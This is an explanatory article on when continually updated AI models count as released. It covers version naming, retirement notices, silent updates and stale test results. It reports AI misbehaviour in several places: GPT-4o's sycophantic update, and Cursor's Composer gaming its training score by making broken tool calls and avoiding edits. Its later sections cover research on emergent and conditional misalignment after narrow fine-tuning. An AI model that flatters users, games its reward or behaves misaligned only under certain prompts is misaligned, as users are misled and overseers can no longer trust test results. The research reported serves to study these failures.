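# When a continually updated AI model counts as released

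## What changes in an AI model after release, and which rules depend on the date

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a program that produces text, computer code or other output in response to a request. Most people use these models over the internet, sending requests to computers that the developer owns or rents. Because the model runs on those computers, the developer can change it at any time, for everybody at once, and often without telling anyone.

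Much of product law developed around goods that leave the factory finished. For a car, legal duties, guarantees and deadlines for lawsuits run from or refer to the day its maker first sold it. An online AI model also has a launch date, but the model the public uses under the same name six months later may be slightly or almost completely different. The law professor Wilf-Townsend argued in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that some regulation nonetheless treats a model as an identifiable product with fixed capacities. Whether a later change counts as a new release depends on the rule, because different rules use release dates for different purposes.

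### The parts of a served model

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. The model underneath Composer, from the coding-tool company Cursor, has roughly a trillion weights, and a copy takes up about a terabyte of storage. Changing the weights takes further training, which is expensive, but putting new ones into service is quick. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks said a running server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds. A single training step also changes only some of the weights, so a file containing just the changes may be a twentieth of the size of the model.

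The service usually puts a system prompt before the user's request. This prompt contains standing instructions, in ordinary language, about tone, forbidden subjects or how to use the available tools. Anyone with access to the prompt can edit it without retraining the model, and the edit can take effect with the next request. Training can also build instructions from the prompt into the model's weights. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor gives Composer a prompt but trains the model so that it would work without one.

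Filters are separate programs that screen requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. GitHub Copilot, another coding tool, had one in 2022. A small statistical model scored each new suggestion using 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, the user didn't see the suggestion. Moving that threshold would change what every user sees without altering the main model's weights.

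Cursor wanted a similar effect in Tab, its autocomplete model, and got it by changing the weights, though to someone typing code the result can look much the same as a stricter filter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the method with a simplified scoring rule. A suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion scores on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training towards a higher score therefore produces a model that shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

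Many models also have tools that let them search the web, read files or run commands on a computer. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its input. A model that gains a search tool can start answering questions about yesterday's news without any change to its weights. With memory features, the service stores notes about a user and inserts them into later conversations, so two people can get different answers to the same question from identical weights.

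Routing determines which model answers a request. A product may have several models behind one name, with a program that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard requests to an expensive one. Cursor's Auto setting, for example, picks the model for the user. If the operator changes the routing rule, a user may get a different model even though none of the models has changed.

The last item that can change is the software that does the arithmetic. Computers store these numbers as approximations, so adding three of them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the differences grow over billions of operations. The type of model underneath Composer sends each piece of text through eight of its 384 sub-networks, and Dzhulgakov described how a discrepancy in the fifth decimal place can change which sub-networks are chosen. According to Dzhulgakov, such differences average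 out in ordinary use and test scores do not change. That makes this the least worrying item on the list, though an operator can also round the weights to fewer digits to save money, and it is hard to say whether that changes the software or the weights.

A model's behaviour can change in at least five ways without any change to its weights, and most of these are cheaper than training. A product's name is also an unreliable guide to what has changed. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor's tool became Grok Build in late November 2026 but kept its harness.

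### New versions, silent updates, fine-tunes and continual learning

Companies name and announce planned new versions. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gave the new model's price and test results and described how Cursor had trained it. Cursor started from the same base as Composer 2, Moonshot's openly available model Kimi K2.5, and trained it further with 25 times as many artificial exercises as before. The announcement also mentioned a much larger model that Cursor and SpaceXAI were training from scratch, with ten times the total computing power. Both further training and training from scratch can lead to a new version number, so a customer can learn little from the number alone about how much of the model is new.

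A silent update is one made without notice. It can change any part of the system, such as the prompt, the filter or the weights behind an existing name. Users may notice only that the answers have changed, and the cause can be hard to establish even when the change is glaring. Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler. xAI blamed unauthorized manipulations, according to *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Béchard, 2025). That phrase does not identify which part someone had altered, and nobody could have worked it out from the answers alone.

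Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data, and either the developer or a customer can do it. A firm might supply a few thousand examples of the work it wants done and get back a variant for its own use, while the original stays the same for everyone else. Both the developer and the customer have then shaped the variant's weights, and the customer may know far less than the developer about what the extra training did.

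Continual learning is training that continues while a model is in use, so its weights keep changing. Conventional releases come months apart, but under continual learning updates may come only hours apart, and each may be too small to announce.

The categories overlap because each is based on a different feature of a change: whether users hear about it, who makes it, or how often it happens. For example, a weight change during continual learning is usually also a silent update.

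### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The best-documented case is Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can ship an improved version "as often as every five hours". Daily Dose of Data Science dates that figure to March 2026, and it is still the latest precise rate Cursor has published for Composer. At that rate, Cursor would ship nearly five new sets of weights a day, and almost 300 in the roughly two months between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Cursor has updated Tab even faster. In September 2025, when Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step.

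Reinforcement learning (RL) makes behaviour more likely if it earned a high score and less likely if it earned a low one. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) from customers' sessions with the current version. It turns their reactions into scores, based for instance on whether an edit survives in the user's code or the user sends an annoyed follow-up. It then adjusts all the weights and tests the result for anything that has got worse. If the test results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

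Speed matters to the method because feedback is most useful when it concerns the version Cursor is about to adjust. Cassano said in the spring of 2026 that Cursor was shipping "every few hours" and trying to shorten the interval, but would have to lengthen it again as the model took on longer tasks, because users take longer to react to those.

Individual updates are small, and Jackson and colleagues report modest gains. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, where some users got one version and others got another, the model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. During such a test, two people who open the product at the same time may be using different weights, so there is no single "current version".

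Small updates can also add up to a change nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, had called a tool incorrectly. Because a discarded example could not receive a bad score, Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed this through monitoring and changed the scoring. The tests before each deployment are a safeguard, but they check for a sharp drop from one version to the next and can miss a slow drift.

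Composer is still a limited form of continual learning, because Cursor gathers feedback from many users, runs the training itself and decides what goes live. Wilf-Townsend considers a more radical possibility, in which one person's use of a model changes its weights. When Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025, no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learned from everyday use the way a brain does. If one did, there could be at least as many models as users. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against discrimination, a software firm retrains the model for the insurance trade, and an insurance agent's daily use then gradually teaches it to discriminate against clients. The version that did the harm would have no release date, though the model it descended from would.

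### Rules that start from a date

Six kinds of rule depend on a release date or on something close to it:

- Market-entry duties fall due when a supplier places a product on the market, which in EU law means supplying it there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of business.
- A test report covers the version that the testers had in front of them, and anyone who relies on it later assumes that the product in use is still the same.
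- A certificate confirms that a product met the requirements when the certifier examined it, and it may stop being valid on a set date or after a substantial modification, a change large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product.
- A warranty on goods typically concerns their condition at delivery and runs for a fixed term from that day.
- Time limits for suing include the limitation period, which in many systems runs from the day the injured person discovered or should have discovered the harm, and the expiry period, which runs from release and ends all claims whatever the person knew.
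- A recall, which takes back, repairs or disables products already in users' hands, has to identify the affected items, and manufacturers often do so by model number and date of production or sale.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 also contain duties that apply only to models above a certain threshold for the total computation used to train them. Legislators use this figure as a rough measure of ability. Wilf-Townsend points out that it becomes less reliable if a model can gain abilities after its initial training ends.

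### The history of Model M

The following history is fictional. M is a general-purpose model that its developer serves over the internet. At launch, the developer offers M both as a snapshot, a version it promises not to change, and under an alias, a name it can later point to other versions.

| Date | Event | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2026 | The developer opens a private preview of M to 20 firms. | Outsiders use M for the first time. |
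| 1 March 2026 | The developer launches M to the public as a snapshot and an alias. | Anyone can use M. |
| 15 April 2026 | The developer edits the system prompt. | The instructions change and the weights do not. |
| 20 June 2026 | The developer moves the alias, unannounced, to weights that it has trained further. | Alias users get new weights, and the snapshot stays as it was. |
| 1 September 2026 | A customer fine-tunes M to rank job applicants, with 0.1% of the original training compute. | The customer has its own variant, for a narrower and more sensitive purpose. |
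| 20 December 2026 | A newly trained model replaces M under the same product name. | The name stays and the model behind it is new. |
| 5 January 2027 | A user follows the product's advice and suffers an injury. | Someone has been hurt. |

The weights behind M's public name change twice in the year, whereas Composer's could change twice in ten hours. Even at M's slower pace, from 20 June two customers who signed up on launch day may be using different models, depending on whether their software calls the snapshot or the alias. On the day of the injury, the first outside firms began using M 360 days ago, the product name has been public for 310 days, and the model that gave the advice has been in service for 16 days.

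## How developers label, fix and retire model versions

Model M's two launch-day customers ended up with different weights because one called a snapshot and the other an alias. Real developers offer the same choice, but you can't always tell from a model's name which kind it is. Anthropic used to end the name of each Claude snapshot with a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the name without the date was an alias. Claude names have had no date since the 4.6 generation, which arrived in February 2026. Anthropic explains in *Model IDs and versioning* that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, even though its undated name looks like an alias. Any updated version gets a new name.

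OpenAI also has both kinds. In January 2026 it moved gpt-realtime-mini, the alias for a voice model, to a snapshot from the previous month. OpenAI's *Changelog* gave the dated name of the older snapshot for customers who wanted to keep using it. Another alias, chat-latest, follows the model that ChatGPT is using. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and had changed the model behind it five times by 24 November. Confusingly, OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot" in the changelog entries about it. The list of snapshots and aliases in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contains only the undated name gpt-6-astra, which could be a snapshot or an alias.

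Google has used serial numbers, as in text-embedding-004 and imagen-3.0-generate-002, and it publishes shutdown dates for its models, according to AI Tools History Archive. Cloud companies that resell other developers' models add their own names. Amazon sells GPT-6 Astra as openai.gpt-6-astra, and a further prefix, "us." or "global.", determines which regions may handle the request, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*.

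### What a fixed name leaves open

OpenAI tells customers that a snapshot keeps "performance and behavior" consistent. Anthropic promises only that the weights and configuration behind a model name stay the same. It may change the request router, the safety filters and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the model's list of candidates. Anthropic advises customers who notice a difference under an unchanged name to suspect an update to this surrounding software.

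The narrower promise is more useful because OpenAI also changes the systems around the model. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers (those whose own software calls the model) and stated that the weights had not changed. In March it fixed a small fault in how GPT-5.4 processed images. On 25 September it fixed a more serious image-processing fault in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three days after their release, and recommended that customers who used images rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had tested how the models handled images on 23 September had tested a system that was no longer sold after the fix, although the model names stayed the same.

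None of these promises covers the system prompt in a consumer app. OpenAI writes the system prompt for ChatGPT, while API customers mostly write their own. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its personality more conversational. It recorded the edit in its *Model Release Notes* but did not change the model's name.

### Why version numbers fit badly, and what a hash can do

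Many software developers use semantic versioning, in which a label such as 2.4.1 indicates whether an update is compatible with earlier versions. A change in the last number means a repair, a change in the middle one means new features that don't break existing uses, and a change in the first means that programs relying on the old version may stop working. This works because a software library comes with a description of what each function accepts and returns, so its developers can check whether a change breaks anything.

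A language model has no such description. It accepts any text, and customers come to depend on undocumented habits, such as the usual length of an answer. A change that helps one customer may break another's product. OpenAI uses semantic versioning for its code libraries, but its *Backward compatibility* classes changes in model behaviour between snapshots as non-breaking, on the grounds that a model's outputs vary by nature. A small step in a model's version number can also bring a noticeable change in behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic adjusted its coding tool before the launch to account for this.

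Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have a much better identifier, which is the hash of the file containing the weights. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing just one of a trillion weights produces a completely different string, so two people whose files have the same hash can be confident, without trusting the developer, that they have the same weights.

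A hash of the weights is a limited way to identify a model version. If an operator rounds the weights or saves them in another format, the hash changes even though the answers may hardly differ. The hash also doesn't cover the prompt, the filters or the serving software. Someone who uses an open-weight model through a website cannot compute the hash of the weights running there.

People who download a model's weights can keep using it after a provider retires it. The data company Snowflake announced in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that it would drop OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on 1 May. Customers who had the files could run them elsewhere. The same day, Snowflake dropped Claude Opus 4, which only Anthropic and its partners can run. Anthropic's own retirement date for the model was more than six weeks later.

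### Retirement notices and automatic upgrades

Developers retire old models mainly to free computers for new ones. How much warning customers get depends on the seller and the model's status. "General availability" means that the developer offers a model for regular business use, while a "preview" is an early version that may be withdrawn quickly. OpenAI advises customers against using previews in critical systems unless they can switch models at short notice. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets one minimum notice period for all publicly released models. Among resellers, Microsoft gives some models only a retirement date, without deprecating them first, and DigitalOcean has a standard two-week procedure that it may adjust to match the developer's schedule.

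| Seller | Minimum notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general availability, 3 for specialized variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail with an error |
| Microsoft | Varies by model | Some go automatically to a newer model |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | They fail with an error |

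The minimum notice periods have exceptions. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, the minimum for specialized variants, though neither model is obviously one. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. Anthropic gave exactly its minimum notice for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing the retirement on 23 November 2026 and retiring the model on 22 January 2027. Anthropic also lists an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release.

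Microsoft's automatic upgrades are convenient but make it harder for customers to know which model they are using. An error message would force them to notice a change, but after an upgrade their software keeps working with answers from another model. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* lists 31 March 2026 as the date when Microsoft would retire standard deployments of GPT-4o and upgrade them.

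Developers also use the term "deprecated" differently. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a deprecated model still works but is scheduled for retirement. In Microsoft's table of models, the deprecation date is the day the model closes to new customers. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model, whereas Microsoft has a separate schedule for them. If OpenAI's rule applied to Model M, the customer who had fine-tuned it to rank job applicants would lose that variant when M's developer retired the original.

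### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of the model's launch in May 2024, all under the same name. When announcing one in August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring this was still a research problem.

The update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers on several criteria and adjusts the model's weights to raise the scores. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence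 of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Composer's unwanted habits also came from optimizing a score based on users' reactions.

The tests before launch had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the version anyway. Over the following weekend, OpenAI saw the problem clearly from user feedback and internal monitoring. It edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within five days users had received the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with an altered prompt, and the old weights again, all under the label GPT-4o.

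In a release note on 25 April, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" in the update that would make the model more proactive. It later admitted that the notes had contained too little information and that it should have announced the update more actively.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Server faults caused Anthropic's trouble that summer. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to machines set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error ended on 4 September, according to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reported that it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Separately, a wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and of Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

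The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. To choose each next word, the serving software first finds the candidates with the highest probabilities. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, and on Google's TPU chips it sometimes returned the wrong candidates. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which calculations had run just before or after it. Differences in arithmetic can evidently do real damage when a fault causes them, though Dzhulgakov found them harmless in ordinary use. Anthropic's repair changed the arithmetic again by switching to an exact method and using more precise numbers for some steps.

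Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. Anthropic's standard tests did not detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules made users' reports harder to investigate. Willison (2025), who writes about software, welcomed the unusual detail of the eventual explanation.

No model name changed during the six weeks between the first fault and the final all-clear on 17 September. That month, Anthropic still told customers in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and did not change. This may have been true of the weights, but not of the answers. The current wording, which separates weights from serving software, is more accurate, although "minor differences" understates the software's effect in 2025.

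### Grok, May and July 2025

xAI's statement on the first Grok incident, reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), gives a time to the minute. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone without authorization edited the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. Whoever made the edit had got round the company's review process, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

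Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. According to an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update late on 7 July then brought discarded instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic remarks. This explanation is more specific than the "unauthorized manipulations" that Béchard reported.

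xAI's account may still be incomplete. The company blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, but Musk wrote on 12 July that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem, because there was too much "garbage" in the foundation model (Maginative, 2025). If Musk was right, some of the trouble was already in the weights and new instructions brought it out. The bot replies publicly on X, so users could see both failures, and its name stayed Grok throughout.

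### Similar cases in 2026

The clearest recent parallel concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the quality problems to three separate changes. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude continued working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one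 evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

At least one of the three changes was therefore in force for all but about six days between 4 March and 20 April. API customers were unaffected, and Anthropic kept its promise about fixed model names. Claude Code's version number did rise with the repairs, but it identifies the program, not the model. Anthropic explained the first change in a message inside the product.

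Users struggled to get Anthropic to acknowledge the decline. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,000 tool calls. ice-ice-bear (2026), a technical blog, credits outside audits like hers with forcing Anthropic to address the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that some users told the company they felt "gaslit". Anthropic said that at first it could not reproduce the problems or distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt.

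On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT at two settings and, by mistake, at a third, Extended, which people choose for longer reasoning. It restored the Extended setting 25 days later, on 4 February. Monitoring can catch faults faster, as in June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model in less than a week because automated tools had detected more flagged content.

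### Proving which version answered

A business that calls a model through the API can collect reasonable evidence of which version it used. OpenAI said in documentation for its older models that each response names the exact version that produced it, even if the request used an alias. Anthropic lets customers export a record of their usage by model. If a customer using Model M's alias had saved every response, and M's developer labelled responses this way, the new weights of 20 June would appear in the customer's log as a new version name. The customer would still have to trust the developer's labels, which statistical tests of the answers can partly check, and the log would not show the prompt edit of 15 April.

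Without such a log, it can be hard to find out when an alias changed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when the alias gpt-4o had begun pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. A reply listed where each alias pointed at the time of writing, but not when gpt-4o had switched. OpenAI's changelog now gives dates for some of these changes.

Customers of a product built on someone else's model may not know which version they are using. A customer of the coding platform Replit had to ask on its forum whether its GPT-4o was a snapshot or an alias, in *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?* The software supplier eCourtDate tells customers to keep calling a stable alias and let eCourtDate change the model behind it, so a customer's log might record only the alias.

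People who use a chatbot in an app have the least evidence of which version they used. They usually see a product or model name, and even an exact date may not identify the version, because two people could get different weights on the same afternoon while OpenAI was withdrawing the GPT-4o update. Published system prompts help somewhat, but in 2025 the news report *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found that xAI and Anthropic were among the few large AI companies to publish theirs. A published prompt is also evidence of what the company intended to run, not necessarily what it ran. In July 2025, a code update made Grok follow instructions that xAI had already discarded.

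Better proof would require a record, for every answer, of the time, the hash of the weights, the full system prompt, the filter and sampling settings, the routing decision, and the serving software and type of chip. Most of these items change far less often than users send requests, so the developer could limit the work by giving each combination a short code and storing that code with the answer. It could also deposit hashes of the records with an outside body every day, which would expose any later alteration without revealing private conversations. The user's transcript could supply the conversation.

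Someone also has to keep the old weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again one day. It acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they are studying. OpenAI may sell some customers continued access after a shutdown, but its deprecation policy contains no commitment to preserve weights. Storage is hardly an obstacle, even at the pace of Cursor's updates. If Cursor saved only the weights that each update changed, two months of Composer updates might fit in about 15 terabytes.

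An expert with the right weights and prompt could put the injured user's question of 5 January 2027 to Model M again. The answer might still differ, because the serving software usually picks words partly at random. If a fault like the one in Claude's compiler caused the original answer, the expert would also need the faulty compiler, the same type of chip and perhaps the calculations that ran just before to reproduce it.

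## When test results stop describing the model in use

An expert who tries to reproduce an old answer needs the exact version that gave it. Someone reading a test report usually needs less. A hospital choosing a chatbot, for example, wants to know whether the model on offer would still get about the same score. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Version A passed the test.
2. The model in use is A, or it behaves like A in the respects tested.
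3. Therefore the result holds for the model in use.

The first premise is documented, but updates can cast doubt on the second in different ways. If the weights change, the model is no longer A, and the conclusion holds only if there is evidence that the new model behaves similarly. Editing the system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but test results also depend on the prompt, tools and settings the testers used. After a new instruction about medical questions, an earlier score for how often the model refuses them may no longer be accurate, though a score for arithmetic probably will be. New filters and tools cause the same problem. A routing change can leave the second premise true for some requests and false for others.

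With continual learning, a model can also drift slowly, and Cursor's tests before each deployment could miss this. Even if no single update makes the second premise false, a hundred updates together may.

Developers know that test scores go out of date. In its system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. If outside testers had examined Model M on launch day, their report would still have described the weights that customers who called the snapshot were using in July, but from 20 June it would no longer have described the weights that alias users were getting.

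### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The best-known evidence is now history. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. They gave both snapshots the same questions, left the system prompt at its default and turned the randomness of the answers down. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

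| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting the "happy numbers" in an interval | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answering medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Giving an opinion when a survey question asks for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answering multi-step questions through a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |

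GPT-3.5 moved the other way on prime numbers, rising from 49.6% in March to 76.2% in June. Nobody could have predicted the June results from the March results, or the direction of one model's change from the other's.

Much of the change was in how GPT-4 answered. Chen and colleagues had asked it to reason step by step about each number. The March version did, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version mostly answered just yes or no. In the coding task, the June version was worse at following the instruction to return only code. It added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. But with the extra text removed, 70% of its programs passed the tests, up from 52% in March.

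An early version of the paper spread widely as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that it confused behaviour with capability. A model gets most of its capabilities from its long and expensive initial training. Later fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. They also found that the mathematics test was flawed, because at that stage all 500 of its numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that neither version was really checking whether a number was prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

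Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the figures in the table come from that revised test. It still showed a drop, from 84% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. Half the numbers were composite, so a model could get the June score by answering "composite" almost every time. But these composites were easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors so that the last digit would not give the answer away, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so about half must have been even. The March version may therefore have scored 84% by spotting easy composites and guessing well on the rest, in which case the drop reflects the loss of only a modest ability.

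The objection is largely right about capability, but the March test results still didn't describe how the model behaved in June. A company that had connected GPT-4 to its software in March because the model's code ran would have found in June that the code no longer did, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought it "little comfort" to such users that the capability was still there. Whether a behavioural change matters depends on what the test was for. If only a model's behaviour changes, a test of whether it *can* help to make a weapon should remain valid, but a test of whether it *will* follow a format may not.

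Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of all answers could therefore have gone from right to wrong while 4.0% went from wrong to right. Some answers vary randomly even when the model is unchanged, so a fair comparison needs a baseline. Chen and colleagues measured one for GPT-3.5 on the opinion survey by running the same snapshot twice. This changed 2.8% of answers for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one, whereas switching from March to June changed 27%.

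Two snapshots three months apart can't show when a change happened, or how typical it was. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a project that asked ChatGPT questions from 21 standard language benchmarks every month, and some every day. According to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%. Their own tasks were fewer and simpler, and some were unusually sensitive to style. A model can change a lot on particular tasks while changing little on broad benchmarks, so a buyer who depends on one task gets little reassurance from stable benchmark scores.

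### What a little fine-tuning can do to safety results

OpenAI made the 2023 changes to its own models and presumably wanted most of them. Research since then has found that a small amount of training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others, including ones nobody thought to retest.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For example, it suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers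 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

Their control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had explicitly asked for it, say for teaching. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied but showed no similar hostility elsewhere. The insecure-code models generally still refused openly harmful requests, so the new model could have scored well on a safety test consisting only of such requests.

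Other researchers have reproduced the effect, though its size varies widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends it from code to incorrect advice in other fields, and reports that subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. This makes the problem harder to catch by reading through the training data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code scored 23.1 percentage points worse on deception. The paper also mentions earlier work that found no effect from insecure code in Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen3-32B. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), two much larger Qwen models did become less aligned, as did GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

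A good initial alignment score does not protect a model from becoming less aligned with further training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that, across models from four families, those better aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). This may be partly because their scores had more room to drop.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports experiments with a Llama model of 8 billion weights and a model from the Qwen family. The researchers fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples of instructions and answers, then sent them harmful requests. To test whether the damage came from examples whose effect on the weights conflicted with the earlier safety training, they picked the 100 examples that conflicted least. Harmful requests still succeeded more than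 52% of the time. These are small models, and the researchers retrained all their weights, which large developers' fine-tuning services may not allow. But a business that fine-tunes a small open-weight model for customer service is doing something very similar.

Retesting after every fine-tune keeps test results accurate only if the test is the right one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, whatever the proportion of insecure code. When a system prompt about coding came before the same questions, the model did give misaligned answers, and they became more frequent as the proportion of insecure code rose. A tester could therefore examine the right weights, find nothing, and be wrong about the product because the product uses a different prompt.

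A single overall score can mislead too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 104 fine-tuned models on Betley and colleagues' questions and on eight separate behaviours. One model scored zero for misalignment on the questions, yet its rate of deception had shifted by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another scored zero even though its discrimination measure had shifted by 0.18. The overall score was still informative, because models with identical scores had much more similar average shifts than models with different ones. But for the customer who fine-tuned Model M to rank job applicants, discrimination matters most, and the usual eight questions could miss a change in it.

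### Measuring whether two versions are the same

If any update might change anything, the second premise needs a measure of how alike two versions are. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published one attempt by outside experts, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They consider when an altered model should count as new under the EU AI Act, and treat changed behaviour as one relevant factor. They propose either measuring the behaviour directly or estimating the change from how the developer modified the model.

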